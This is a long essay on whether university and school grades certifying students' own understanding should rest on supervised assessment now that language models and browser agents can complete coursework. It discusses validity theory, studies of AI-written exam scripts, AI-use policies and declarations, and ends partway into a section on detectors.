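# Moving Assessments of Understanding to Settings Without Language Models

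## What a grade is meant to show, and the argument for supervised assessment

Supervised assessment is graded work that a student does in front of an examiner or invigilator who controls what help is available. The usual forms are written exams in a hall, tests in class and oral exams. Essays, problem sets, programming assignments and take-home exams are unsupervised, because students do them wherever they like and nobody can observe what help they use. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its competitors, can now produce most of that unsupervised work from a short instruction. Many teachers, universities and regulators have concluded that a grade certifying a student's own understanding must rest on work done where no model is available. Whether they are right depends first on what grades are for.

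### What a grade certifies, and to whom

Most people who rely on a grade never see the work behind it. Admissions tutors use it to decide who is ready for the next course, professional bodies to decide who may practise, and employers to decide whom to interview. *Assessment Validity in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), a Norwegian study of exam results, calls this the certification function of universities, in which a pass signals that the student has the minimum ability required for further study, a profession or the labour market. The signal works only if the grade reasonably indicates what the student can do independently.

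Teachers call work summative if it counts towards a grade or qualification, and formative if students do it for practice and feedback. Only summative work certifies anything, but the same essay often serves both purposes, which is one reason people mix up arguments about certification with arguments about learning.

### Validity

Testing specialists treat the trustworthiness of a grade as a question of validity. The usual reference is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the American Educational Research Association published jointly with two other American bodies. Its opening chapter, *Validity* (2014), defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use. The construct is the knowledge or ability that the test is designed to measure.

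Suppose a history student gets 68 for an essay on the causes of the First World War, and the department takes the mark to show that the student can analyse evidence. That ability is the construct, meaning what the grade is supposed to measure. Validity applies to the department's interpretation of the mark, not to the essay. The 68 may be excellent evidence that somebody produced a good essay but poor evidence that this student has the ability.

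*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), by the psychologist Samuel Messick, describes two ways a reading like this can fail, in terms the field still uses. One is construct-irrelevant variance, where the mark reflects something other than the construct. This can lower marks, as when heavy reading demands in a science test penalise weak readers. It can also raise them, which Messick called "construct-irrelevant easiness". His example was a reading test whose passage some candidates already know well. An essay that a model wrote also fits the description, because its high mark has little to do with the student's powers of analysis.

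The other failure is construct underrepresentation, where the task samples too little of what it is supposed to measure. If the history department replaces its essay with fifty minutes of writing from memory, it learns something about how the student handles remembered evidence at speed, but not whether the student can find sources, notice that two of them conflict, or abandon a bad argument after a week. The change removes one threat to validity and may well increase the other. Messick held that both threats operate in every assessment, so choosing between the essay and the exam means comparing two imperfect measures.

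What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct being measured, and people disagree about constructs. Messick's example was skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which contaminates a measure of mathematical knowledge but is part of the broader ability that American mathematics teachers call "mathematical power". Help from a language model likewise contaminates a mark meant to show that a student can analyse evidence unaided, but it is part of the performance if the department wants to know whether graduates can produce a sound analysis with the tools that analysts use. The department therefore has to specify which of these abilities the mark is meant to show.

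### How unsupervised work came to count

For much of the twentieth century, supervised exams were the main form of assessment. In the 1960s and into the 1970s, a British student's whole degree class could depend on eight or ten three-hour papers, sometimes taken within a single week, according to Hachette Learning's *Preparing for university assessments*. People had long been dissatisfied with that system. *Continuous assessment* (1969) traces one alternative to 1921, when Helen Wodehouse introduced it for trainee teachers at Bristol University.

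The case for coursework rested largely on validity. Gibbs and Simpson (2005) collected the evidence in *Conditions Under Which Assessment Supports Students' Learning*. In one study they cite, psychology students took tests on a cognitive psychology course that some of them had finished up to 13 years earlier. How much they still knew correlated with their old coursework marks but not with their old exam marks. Marks were also higher for coursework. Across 1,712 modules at Oxford Polytechnic, modules with only coursework had marks 3.5% higher on average than modules with only exams. Some possible explanations for that gap favor coursework and others don't. All of this research also dates from a time when students usually wrote the essays they submitted.

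Take-home exams spread for similar reasons. Students take them anywhere, without an invigilator, over days instead of hours. Bengtsson (2019), in *Take-Home Exams in Higher Education*, reviewed 35 works on the format. The benefits cited most often were reduced anxiety, the testing of higher-order skills and saved class time. The main risk cited was cheating, so Bengtsson advised against take-home exams for simple recall. By the 2020s, work outside the exam hall was widespread. King Alfred School's *The Variety of Assessment Methods in Higher Education* (2024), a survey of British degree courses, found none that relied on exams alone. Coursework and practical work made up an average of 28.9% of the final result in physics and 58.6% in computer science.

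English schools went further in the same direction, then reversed course well before language models could write a school essay. *Whatever happened to school-based assessment in England's GCSEs and A levels?* (2016), by Dennis Opposs of the exam regulator Ofqual, describes this history. When the GCSE, the main exam at age 16, began in 1988, most subjects included coursework, because written exams are a poor way to assess experiments, drama or extended writing. One English syllabus with no exam became so popular that the great majority of 16-year-olds took it. By the early 2000s, worries were growing about whether the coursework was pupils' own, and from 2009 schools had to run "controlled assessment", which pupils completed under varying degrees of supervision by their own teachers.

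Controlled assessment went badly. In foreign languages, pupils memorised a prepared text and wrote it out under supervision, so the task tested memory. In a survey that Ofqual commissioned in 2014, 220 of 548 respondents described practices they had seen or heard of in controlled assessment, most often teachers correcting drafts and handing them back for another attempt. The respondents were self-selected, so the proportion means little, but some admitted breaking the rules to raise weak pupils' grades. Ofqual then cut coursework from 25% of the marks to zero in history, geography, physics and English literature, but kept it at 60% in drama. The supervisors were teachers whose schools the government judged by the results, which largely explains why their supervision failed.

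When the pandemic closed exam halls, universities let students take assessments in places of their own choosing. Inspera's *How do we balance assessment security and flexibility in e-assessment* (2023), a report from a company that sells exam software, judged the change a moderate success but pointed to a marked rise in cheating, shown in self-reports and in the growing use of commercial cheating companies.

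In contract cheating, a student pays someone else to do an assignment. A ghostwritten essay is original, so software that compares it with existing texts finds no match. Australia banned commercial providers in 2020. Universities therefore already faced the problem of students submitting original work that someone else had written. Most students never hired a ghostwriter, which costs money and takes days, but a language model can write an essay in seconds, often for free. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (Ansari, 2026) cites a 2026 survey in which 94% of British students reported using AI for assessed work, though that figure covers everything from checking a definition to handing in a generated essay.

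### From "did the student cheat?" to "what does this mark show?"

Universities first treated the use of language models as misconduct. *Validity matters more than cheating* (Dawson, Bearman and colleagues, 2024) argued that this was the wrong way to frame the problem, and much of the later debate starts from that paper.

Dawson and colleagues begin by asking why cheating is bad. Their main point is that cheating matters to an institution because the resulting mark misstates what the student can do, as can happen without cheating when a disabled student is given an exam they cannot properly sit. Two other common answers are that cheating is unfair to other students and that it harms the cheater's own learning. The philosopher Mathieu Bouville rebuts both. He argues that where grades measure each student against a fixed standard, one student's undeserved A does not lower anyone else's mark,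 and that universities do not punish part-time jobs and hobbies, which also harm learning. The first rebuttal is too quick, since Dawson and colleagues themselves concede that incompetent graduates devalue everyone's degree. That concession supports their main point.

Seen this way, the use of AI becomes unacceptable when it threatens validity, and the fault lies in the design of the assessment. A university that gives no credit for work whose author it cannot establish is assessing, and need not punish anyone. Dawson and colleagues also say that institutions should not set rules that students will probably break, because markers then read every result on the false assumption that everyone complied. Suppose that thirty students in a class of a hundred ignore a ban on AI and the marker cannot tell which thirty. Thirty marks are then wrong, and outsiders have no reason to trust the marks of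 the seventy honest students either. On this view, assessments that depend on students not using AI, but cannot stop them from using it, are of little use where the stakes are high.

Guy Curtis, an Australian researcher on academic integrity, rejects that last step. According to Ansari, Curtis thinks universities need a category of work in which students may use AI within limits, and would enforce those limits with several imperfect sources of evidence, including detectors. The disagreement is partly empirical, because it depends on how much those sources can establish together.

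Dawson and colleagues criticize measures against cheating as much as cheating itself, and they do not advocate supervised exams as the general answer. Their article is conceptual and reports no new data. They suggest that a realistic take-home assignment may resemble the ability being assessed more closely than a high-security multiple-choice test does, and they cite evidence of more third-party cheating in exams than in assignments. They treat validity as a case that an institution builds from several pieces of evidence, and a measure against cheating can strengthen one part of that case while weakening another.

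### The argument in five premises

The *Standards* recommend testing such a case by breaking the intended interpretation of a score into separate propositions and looking for evidence for each, because strong evidence for one does not make up for weak evidence for another. The argument for supervised assessment has five such propositions.

1. Institutions award some grades as evidence that a student has a certain ability unaided.
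2. Language models can produce the unsupervised work on which those grades rest.
3. Neither rules against using models nor attempts to detect them can establish whether a given student used one.
4. Supervised settings can keep models out well enough for the purpose.
5. What institutions lose by supervising, in validity, fairness and money, is worth losing for the sake of grades that are true.

If all five hold, those grades should rest on supervised work.

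The argument needs premise 3 as well as premise 2 because models' ability to write essays would do little harm if a dependable detector existed. Together with premise 1, they show that something is wrong with existing grades, but not that supervision is the cure, since a department could accept all three and decide to certify something else or stop grading the work. The case for supervision in particular depends on premises 4 and 5, which are both matters of degree. No exam room is perfectly secure, so the standard in premise 4 is "well enough", and that standard is higher for a surgeon's exam than for a first-year elective. Premise 5 requires a value judgement as well as evidence, because it involves weighing the harm of false grades against different kinds of harm to other people.

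The conclusion applies only where premise 1 holds. Ansari distinguishes tasks that exclude AI, which can show what a student does unaided, from tasks that permit it, which show the quality of the work the student produces with the tools available. A nursing school that certifies that its graduates can work out a drug dose in their heads is making a claim about unaided ability, so the argument applies in full. A design course that grades a finished product, however the students made it, makes no such claim, so the argument gives it no reason to change. Most grades fall between these two cases. A transcript that reads "Statistics II: B" doesn't show whether the student used a language model to earn the B, a question nobody needed to ask before 2022.

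Ansari compared a similar claim, that institutions should test unaided ability directly in controlled conditions, with 55 policy and guidance documents, mostly from universities. The documents contained support for this as one component of a degree, but none for a general return to invigilation. Of these, 21 mentioned oral exams or checks on the student's working process. The sample is weighted towards Britain, and one person made the final coding decisions. The documents also record what institutions say they do, which is weak evidence that the approach works.

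### A separate argument about learning

The discussion so far concerns certification, the need for grades to be accurate. Teachers often worry instead that students who can hand their homework to a model will stop practising. These problems need different remedies. One well-supervised final exam could make every grade in a course accurate even if half the class learned almost nothing until the last fortnight, while a term of diligent ungraded homework could teach students a great deal without certifying what they had learned.

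Oxford and Cambridge long kept the work students learned from separate from the exams that measured their learning. In the traditional system Gibbs and Simpson describe, students wrote an essay a week and read it aloud to a tutor, who responded on the spot. Often only the final exams, after three years, counted towards the degree. Few universities can afford weekly individual tutorials. Elsewhere, marks became the usual way to get students to do the work, and Gibbs and Simpson report the common observation that students rarely write essays that do not count. They also explicitly put learning ahead of measurement, warning that the most cheat-proof systems often go with "dull and lifeless learning". Anyone who accepts that will give more weight to the drawbacks of supervision in premise 5.

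However, students can be made to practise without marks. Gibbs and Simpson describe an engineering course at Strathclyde University where lecturers became too busy to mark the weekly problem sheets. Students stopped doing them, and exam marks fell. The lecturers then made the sheets compulsory again and had students occasionally assess one another's work, with no marks attached. Exam results rose well above their level when staff did all the marking. This was only one course, in a study from 1991, and its students had to solve the problems themselves to have anything to hand in.

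## When understanding has to be shown without help

The argument for supervised assessment rests on institutions' long practice of awarding some grades as evidence of what a student can do unaided. It is less obvious that they should continue this practice when most graduates will have a language model open while they work. Course descriptions usually promise that students will "understand" something, so the answer depends largely on what understanding is and whether someone who can perform only with a tool has it.

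### What assessors mean by understanding

In *What Is Understanding?*, the education researcher David Perkins distinguishes understanding from knowledge and skill, which are easier to test. Knowledge is information a student can reproduce on request, such as what the Magna Carta was for. Skill is routine performance on request, such as arithmetic. Understanding is the ability to think and act flexibly with what one knows, for example by explaining it, justifying it or applying it to an unrehearsed case. Perkins gives the example of a physics question about whether an object that falls from a plane in level flight, without air resistance, lands ahead of the plane, behind it or directly below. The question contains no numbers, so a student who can only put values into formulas is stuck. A student who understands motion can work out that the object keeps the plane's forward speed and lands directly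 below.

Many philosophers describe understanding in similar terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of car mechanics, who can make sense of an engine they have never seen and predict how changing one part will affect the others. Some philosophers argue that understanding takes no mental abilities beyond those involved in ordinary knowledge. An examiner doesn't need to settle that dispute, because both sides would accept the same signs of understanding: the student can explain the idea, apply it to a new case, find the mistake in a flawed answer and say what would change under different conditions.

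Whether a case is new depends on the student. One teacher in Perkins's account asked pupils to invent a classification for the contents of a junk drawer. This showed understanding because they had never done it before. Perkins notes that it would have shown little if they had already done it five times. Likewise, even a clever exam question becomes a test of recall once students have drilled it. Understanding also comes in degrees. A student may explain the causes of the Boston Tea Party well and still struggle to relate it to a modern protest.

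A good product is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (Technical University of Munich, 2026) describes a large university study in which AI help, compared with traditional resources, improved students' performance on programming tasks but made no significant difference to their conceptual understanding. Anyone who judged the students' understanding by their programs would have wrongly concluded that AI help had improved it. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (Mahmoud, 2026) uses the term "comprehension debt" for the gap between what people can produce with AI and what they can later explain, test, modify and justify.

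Directing a model well is a separate skill. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (Akbar, Challen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of about seventy computing teachers, who thought that working well with AI involves stating goals clearly, dividing up the work and managing an agent's progress, much as one manages a research team. The workshop collected teachers' experience but took no measurements. Still, the distinction is familiar from human managers, some of whom run projects well without being able to do the work themselves.

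### Why unaided ability might matter

People who use a model's answer need some knowledge that the model did not supply to decide whether to trust it. Mahmoud cites research in which stronger beginners ignored a model's poor suggestions while struggling students followed them further off course. Fluent answers can be most persuasive to the people least able to challenge them. Students also cannot rely on feeling that they understand. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they know how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedalling drives a bicycle, but are badly wrong.

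People disagree about how much unaided skill a good judge needs. Some teachers at the workshop thought that reading code would come to matter more than writing it. Others replied that criticising code without being able to program is like criticising music without knowing any theory. A separate group doubted that even reading code would last as a human skill, since models increasingly review each other's work. This doubt is serious because people will have less reason to inspect routine output as models make fewer mistakes and automatic checks improve. But they will still have to notice when a model has correctly answered the wrong question, and somebody will have to take responsibility for the result.

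Some work also happens without tools. A teacher answers a pupil's question on the spot, an engineer objects to a plan in a meeting, and a lawyer may be unable to send a client's papers to an outside service. The same is true of job interviews, which the workshop's teachers found useful for motivating students. But these situations make up only part of most jobs, so they can't justify testing everything on a syllabus from memory.

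The remaining reason is that later learning depends on what students can already do without help. Perkins wants schools to teach for understanding, yet insists that nobody gets far without a base of routine knowledge and skill. A student who has to look up every step of algebra will struggle to follow a calculus proof. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review of research, also treats remembering and understanding as foundations in every academic subject, and warns that AI can compromise analysis and reasoning if students use it to avoid the struggle that builds those skills. The evidence that outsourced homework weakens learning supports the same conclusion. This is a reason to check fluency before students start a course that depends on it, which may be in the final year as well as the first. It is a weaker reason to put the result on a transcript, since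 an ungraded diagnostic test might be enough.

### The calculator comparison

Calculators are the usual precedent for letting students use language models. Ansari attributes the comparison to Ethan Mollick, a business professor who argues that the new capability is permanent, so assessment has to adapt to it. The strongest version of the argument is that if a machine will always do something better and more cheaply, learning to do it by hand takes time students could spend on harder things. Teachers may also mistake the skills they happened to learn for the foundations of the subject. Akbar and colleagues concede part of this. Many teachers learned their foundations before AI tools existed and have little experience of learning them any other way, so they find it hard to say which struggles are still necessary.

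The comparison holds where the machine does a routine step and the student decides what the step is for. If a statistics course aims to teach students to choose and interpret a test, students lose nothing when software does the sums. The same is true when a model formats the bibliography for a history essay.

The comparison with calculators fails when the machine also chooses the method. A calculator doesn't help a student who doesn't know whether to multiply or divide. A language model can take the question as the teacher set it, choose a method, carry it out and write the explanation that assessors had relied on as evidence of understanding. And calculators didn't end unaided testing. GCSE mathematics in England has one paper without a calculator and two with one, so the precedent favours testing both ways.

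### Tools as part of the mind

A more radical objection is that "unaided" marks no important boundary. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that the mind can extend beyond the skin and skull, because things in the environment can be part of a person's thinking if they play the right active role. Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps in a notebook the facts that other people would memorise. They hold that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for others, so what is written there can count among his beliefs. Brie Gertler, a critic of the argument, gives the example of a calculator that someone always carries and consistently uses, which on this view may be part of that person's cognitive system. If a model can play a similar role, an exam without it assesses only part of the student's mind.

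Stuart argues in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding, Applied to the Case of AI-Assisted Science* that people have a practical kind of understanding when they have the skills to achieve their aims through the actions available to them. A scientist who works skilfully with AI could have this understanding. But people must also be responsible for having these skills, which they can learn and partly control, so a student who pastes a question into a language model and copies the answer has done little to qualify.

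An assessor can accept the extended-mind thesis and still ask the student to put the model away. A neurologist who wants to know how Otto's disease is progressing will test him without his notebook, and can do so without taking a view on where his mind ends. A social worker who wants to know whether Otto can live alone will let him keep it. Both tests are legitimate. The thesis is about what can count as thinking, and it does not settle which abilities a certificate should describe.

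A chatbot is also a poor match for the notebook. Clark and Chalmers stress that Otto trusts the entries automatically because he accepted them when he wrote them down. A student has not already accepted a model's answer to a new question. Students who trust it automatically are not exercising judgement, and those who check it are relying on something other than that answer. The closest equivalent to Otto's notebook is a student's own notes, built up over a term, which open-book exams already allow.

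Students can learn from a model. Philosophers disagree about whether one person can give another understanding just by telling them something. Some think it is possible when the listener already has the right concepts. One student may therefore understand a model's explanation while another can only repeat it, and an assessor has to test them afterwards to tell which students understand.

### Graduates who will work with AI

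The most practical objection is about validity. If graduates will always have language models available at work, an exam without models tests them under conditions they won't meet and leaves out much of what their jobs require. Mahmoud points out that coding agents now edit files, run tests and pursue goals across a whole project, so new software engineers increasingly supervise delegated work.

This is a good argument for requiring AI in some assessments, but it doesn't show that every assessment should allow it. Mahmoud recommends a mixture, partly because supervisors need the fundamentals to evaluate what the agents produce. Adding AI to an existing task isn't enough. University West's *What do we actually measure when students use AI?* warns that a course which assumes AI use but keeps its old outcomes and assessments is measuring something else, and it isn't quite clear what. According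 to *Assessment Design in the GenAI Era* (2026), an assessment that builds in AI is valid only if the teacher redefines the target performance to make the student's critical judgement visible.

### Letting the learning outcome decide

These arguments support different rules for different abilities, so a university can't sensibly start with one rule about AI. Florian Klapproth, whose 2026 paper Ansari builds on, proposes that the learning outcome, meaning what students should be able to do by the end, should determine whether a teacher prohibits AI, permits it, permits it with documentation or requires it. His proposal extends "constructive alignment", John Biggs's principle that teaching and assessment should both match the intended outcomes. Klapproth adds that outcomes must now specify whether students perform with or without AI.

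Some universities give similar advice. The University of Graz tells teachers to check whether the learning outcomes indicate that students should use AI in an exam. Lund University's *A process for implementing decisions about examination* also starts with the outcomes, then asks teachers to identify essential skills, such as writing, that the course design may have left implicit. That step matters because an outcome such as "critically evaluate sources" doesn't specify whether the student has to do it alone.

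Many institutions instead use a scale of permitted AI use, from none to full use with human oversight. *Implementing GenAI-Supported Learning in Software Engineering and Computer Science Education* (2026) objects that such scales regulate AI use without explicitly connecting it to what students should learn. The version that the University of Waterloo recommends partly makes that connection, since its "No AI" level is meant for foundational knowledge and essential skills.

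Ansari turns the outcome-first rule into nine questions, paraphrased here:

1. What is the learning outcome?
2. Can AI already do this work, and how long is that answer likely to last?
3. Do students have to show that they can do it without AI?
4. Is using AI part of what the qualification certifies?
5. What evidence of the students' own thinking does the teacher need?
6. Which format provides that evidence?
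7. Should the teacher prohibit, limit, permit or require AI?
8. How will the teacher check that the learning is real: from the product, the process, oral questions, observation, supervision or some combination?
9. What will the design mean for validity, reliability, fairness, accessibility, workload, privacy and relevance to the profession?

Permission is the seventh question in Ansari's chain, but many of the policies Ansari read start with it. Ansari also replaces Klapproth's "permitted with documentation" with "limited", because documentation is a way of checking work and so belongs under question 8. Premise 1 of the argument for supervision amounts to answering "yes" to question 3, but the chain has no rule for when to give that answer. Teachers have to work it out from the subject and from how other people will use the grade. Nobody has yet tested whether the procedure leads to more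 valid assessments, and Ansari presents it as a proposal.

### Five versions of one essay

Ansari applies the chain to a standard psychology assignment, a 500-word description of Albert Bandura's social learning theory, which holds that people learn much of their behaviour by watching others. Version A is the unchanged assignment. Students summarise public knowledge, which a model can do easily, so an essay written at home is almost no evidence about the student.

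In Version B, students get two studies and a case, and must decide whether Bandura's theory or a rival explains the case better. This question is much better by Perkins's standard because students have to apply the theory, but a model can also draft a plausible answer. Ansari uses the term "friction" for such changes, which make AI less convenient or less effective for a while, though the effect fades as models improve. In-person checks on the student, such as supervision or unpredictable oral questions, provide what Ansari calls "assurance."

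In version C, students also hand in their research question, search strategy, annotated sources, plan, drafts and a reflection. The teacher can see a process, but it may not be the one the student followed, since a student can reconstruct these documents afterward. Ansari would add a short oral or supervised check.

Version D changes the outcome itself. Students receive an AI-written account of Bandura, find its errors, check its claims against sources, improve it and justify their changes. This tests how well they evaluate AI output, which may be the aim of a course. But students working at home can give this task to a model too. One teacher at the computing workshop asked for transcripts of students' evaluations of AI work, and students used AI to produce the transcripts.

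In version E, students write with whatever help they like and then defend specific choices aloud. Ansari regards this as assured, because a model cannot take the oral exam. The workshop's teachers had noticed that some students do well in oral exams after closely studying AI-written work, though they lack the skill to produce it. Those students do understand Bandura, which is enough if the course certifies only that understanding. If it also certifies that they can construct a written argument, the oral exam hasn't tested that.

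The five options leave out a simpler one. The teacher could set version B in a supervised room, with the two studies and the case printed on the exam paper. That would test whether students can apply the theory unaided, and nobody would have to establish who wrote the answer.

### Four cases

Nursing students need to calculate doses. If a doctor orders 15 mg of a drug per kilogram for an 18 kg child, and the liquid contains 24 mg per millilitre, the child needs 270 mg, or 11.25 ml. A misplaced decimal point gives 112.5 ml, and a nurse who is fluent in these calculations will see that half a glass of medicine can't be right for a small child. The school should bar AI from the dose calculation test, because the nurse is one of the last people who can catch the error. It can still allow a calculator if the test is meant to assess safe dosing under ward conditions. Where hospitals use software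 that recommends doses, students could take a separate test in which they decide whether to follow its recommendation.

A language learner's letter is an even clearer case, because it exists only as a sample of what the student can write. Perkins remarks that a student who can discuss French grammar but can't use it flexibly is missing something, and a student who can get correct French only from a model is missing more. The teacher should bar AI from the graded letter. Only four of the 55 documents in Ansari's sample prohibit AI by default, and one of them is from Imperial College London's language centre. Students also shouldn't see the topic in advance, since English pupils in controlled language assessments wrote out texts they had memorised. A professional translation course has a different learning outcome, and could reasonably require students to correct machine translations.

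For students learning to build applications, the rules on AI should change during the degree. An introductory course should bar AI from its graded tests, because later courses assume that students can follow code and find faults in it. An advanced project can require AI. In one course from the workshop, students worked on roughly half of a commercial system that had taken about a hundred programmers a year to build. The teacher deliberately set more than they could finish, expecting them to use AI, and came to think that the course had really been teaching them to break problems down. Mahmoud suggests finding out what each student understands by having them explain, verify, modify and account for the software. Asking a student to make a change some weeks later, without AI, tests several of these at once.

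The history student is the hardest case of the four. A department may well want to certify that the student can build a long argument alone. But it can't enforce a limit on AI use at home, such as allowing AI only to find sources and correct grammar while the student supplies the thesis and the reasoning. Ansari counts such a limit as mere friction unless the department adds a check. The department does better to allow AI in the essay and grade it as work done with the available tools. It can then bar AI from a supervised session in which the student defends the argument and responds to a source that contradicts it. Together, the essay and the session show how good the finished essay is and how well the student understands it. The department still has no practical way to observe whether the student could have built the argument alone over several weeks.

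## Why the author of unsupervised work can rarely be established

A department could reasonably seek evidence of unaided ability from work done at home if language models did such work badly, or if markers could tell which students had relied on one. Models now do such work well. It is harder to say whether markers can tell, because they can catch some students using several kinds of evidence.

### What models can do with an assignment

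*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known test, carried out at the University of Reading in the summer of 2023. The researchers set up accounts for 33 fictitious psychology students and entered them for real exams in five undergraduate modules. Students took these exams at home, writing either four short answers in two and a half hours or a 1,500-word essay in eight hours. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, wrote all 63 of the fictitious students' scripts from a standard one-sentence instruction. The researchers removed stray reference lists and formatted the essays, but didn't change the wording. The markers didn't know about the experiment, and had the usual guidance on spotting misconduct but no detection software.

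Markers raised concerns about four of the 63 AI scripts, so 94% went undetected. Only two of the four concerns mentioned AI. The undetected scripts scored roughly five percentage points higher than real students' scripts, or about half a degree class. The researchers also drew random sets of real scripts, each as large as the AI set in the same module, and compared the medians. Across the modules, the AI set had the higher median 83.4% of the time. It usually had the lower median in the one final-year module, but that module had only three AI scripts.

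Some of the real students may have used AI too, so the comparison wasn't strictly with unaided work. The detection rate is probably higher than it would be for actual cheating, since a student who wanted to cheat would have good reason to edit the AI's text before submitting it.

*Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (Borges, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 5,579 science and engineering questions from 50 courses at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, using eight styles of prompt for each question. The most common of the eight answers, which a student could pick out without knowing the subject, was right for 65.8% of the questions. At least one of the eight was right for 85.1%, which is roughly what a student could achieve who recognises a correct answer but can't produce it. Using the most common answer, GPT-4 scored at least 50% on multiple-choice questions in 89% of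 courses and on open questions in 77%. The study left out projects, and GPT-4 itself graded the open answers for most of the analysis, slightly more generously than human graders did on a sample.

Both studies are dated, since GPT-4 is several generations old. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (July 2026) scored three newer models on 615 open-ended questions about business cases, using the criteria in instructors' own solutions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4%, GPT-5.4 87.2% and Gemini 3 Flash Preview 81.6%. Far fewer answers met every criterion in full, but this offers courses little protection because markers give partial credit and newer models have already replaced these three. A committee at MIT (2026) concluded in August that AI can produce credible solutions to almost any written assignment in the institute's undergraduate curriculum, including proofs, essays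 and code.

Using a capable model doesn't guarantee a good mark. *Students’ Use of Generative AI Tools in Multiple Choice Exams* describes an experiment with 112 graduate students at Georgia Tech, who could use AI in one of two midterm exams. Access was associated with better scores only when students were well prepared to use the tools. But the exam software blocked copying and pasting, and students were instructed to review whatever the AI produced. Students writing an essay unsupervised don't face these obstacles.

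### Agents that take the whole course

A student who gets an essay from a chatbot still has to paste in the question and hand in the answer. Agents, which are programs that operate a browser or computer for their user, can do that part too. In February 2026 the entrepreneur Advait Paliwal launched Einstein, an agent for Canvas, a website many universities use to post course materials and collect work. Its advertised services included watching the lectures, writing the papers and submitting the homework. UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026) reprints an Inside Higher Ed report that such agents can complete entire online courses.

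A journalist tested this for The Atlantic's *Is Schoolwork Optional Now?* (2026) by enrolling in a free online introduction to statistics. Einstein completed all eight modules and seven quizzes in less than an hour with a perfect score, while the journalist barely looked at the website. It took one quiz 15 times, which few degree courses would allow. The result therefore applies more to self-paced courses with automatic marking than to a seminar with a term paper, although other models can write the paper.

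Einstein is no longer available, but general-purpose tools can do similar work. In *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces*, Mills describes trying Perplexity's Comet browser in a free Canvas account, where it went straight to completing quizzes. According to EdTech Magazine's *What Can Higher Ed IT Do About the Agentic AI Cheating Crisis?*, no major learning platform can reliably distinguish a student from an agent acting for the student. IT之家's *智能体成“逃课神器”？* (2026), a Chinese account of a New York Times report from August, describes American students who give agents whole online courses and spend the time on their phones or playing games, but it gives no reliable idea of how many do so.

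Agents also create problems for other students. The University of Iowa warns that these tools ask for a student's login details, which give the AI access to the class list and classmates' discussion posts. An educator interviewed for 404 Media's *What’s the Point of School When AI Can Do Your Homework?* worries most about students who work full time or are raising families and can't come to a classroom. They depend on online courses and will lose the benefit if employers stop trusting the results.

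### What the surveys show

The Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a British think tank, surveyed 1,054 full-time undergraduates for its 2026 report with Kortext, a company that sells a digital study platform. Advance HE's *Governance News Alert* summarises the findings. In the survey, 95% of students used AI in some way, up from 66% in 2024, and 94% used it in assessed work. They increasingly used it to explain concepts, summarise material and organise ideas. Fewer students than in 2025 said they had it generate text directly.

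A university can't work out from these figures how many of its marks are wrong. Having a model explain a difficult article may improve a student's understanding, and students who hand in generated essays have little reason to admit it, even in a survey. But the figures do show that asking whether a student used AI is nearly useless, because the answer is almost always yes. A marker needs to know which parts of the thinking the student did, and a finished essay contains very little information about that.

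### Bans, traffic lights and declarations

The easiest remedy is to change the instructions, for example by adding "AI for spelling only" to the top of an essay question. Thomas Corbin, Phillip Dawson and Danny Liu, who study assessment at Australian universities, call this a discursive change because it alters only what teachers tell students about a task. It works only if students choose to follow the instructions. A structural change, such as having students write the conclusion in class, alters the task itself.

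Barba and Stegner (2026), in *The Conversational Exam*, argue that instructions of this kind create an "enforcement illusion" because teachers cannot reliably check whether students obey them. One of the two had seen high marks lose their meaning in an engineering computing course, where students pasted the homework questions into a chatbot and resubmitted its code to the automatic grader until it passed. The course did not test a ban, though, because the instructor had decided to welcome AI that year.

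A ban on AI in homework is hardest on honest students, who give up the help while others keep it and may get lower marks as a result. Students told MIT's committee that they were most tempted to hand work over to AI when they feared missing a deadline. A broad ban can also block assistive technology that some disabled students need.

Rules are still useful, because some students will follow them and a university can't fairly punish anyone for breaking a rule it never stated. About a third of the students in the HEPI survey thought their institution encouraged AI use and a similar share thought it discouraged it, so instructions could be much clearer. MIT's *AI use policy and resources for instructors* (2026) repeats the committee's advice that every class post a clear policy and explain the reasons for it. This is good teaching practice, but it doesn't make the resulting mark better evidence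 about a particular student.

Many universities now prefer a scale to a ban. In a traffic-light scheme, red means no AI, amber means AI for certain purposes and green means free use. Of the 55 policy documents that Ansari collected, 31 define categories of AI use. University College London has three, and ZHAW, a Swiss university of applied sciences, has nine, from "AI-free" to "AI-produced". These categories give teachers and students a shared vocabulary, but amber is the hardest to enforce. If it allows AI for planning an essay but not for drafting it, one student might plan with a model and write every sentence alone, while another has the model do both and changes some words. The marker receives two competent essays and has no dependable way to tell which student followed the rule.

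Declarations are meant to fill this gap by having students say what they did. Some universities ask for a general statement, others for a list of every tool and its purpose, and some, including the University of Toronto, for an appendix of prompts and outputs. Compliance can be poor. Ansari cites a British business school where 74% of students left blank a compulsory declaration on the coursework cover sheet. In a small survey at a Brazilian law faculty, 71% of 94 respondents said they didn't disclose their use of AI in their work.

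A blank declaration of AI use does not prove misconduct, because the student may have used nothing, overlooked the box or been unsure whether a grammar checker counts. Completed declarations are also hard to interpret, because students who admit to too much risk a penalty, while those who claim to have used AI only for proofreading risk very little if nobody can check. Declarations are therefore most informative where students are not penalized for honesty, for example in a course that allows any use of AI, where the teacher wants to know which uses helped. Where only some uses are allowed, declarations are least reliable for the students the university is worried about.

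### What detectors can establish

An AI detector uses statistical patterns in a text to estimate whether a model wrote it. Early detectors did badly. Scarfe and colleagues recount that OpenAI's detector correctly identified only 26% of AI-written text and that the company withdrew it. Turnitin, which sells software for submitting and checking student work, at first claimed to detect 97% of ChatGPT's writing with a false positive rate below 1%. It later acknowledged that results in real use differed from those in its laboratory.

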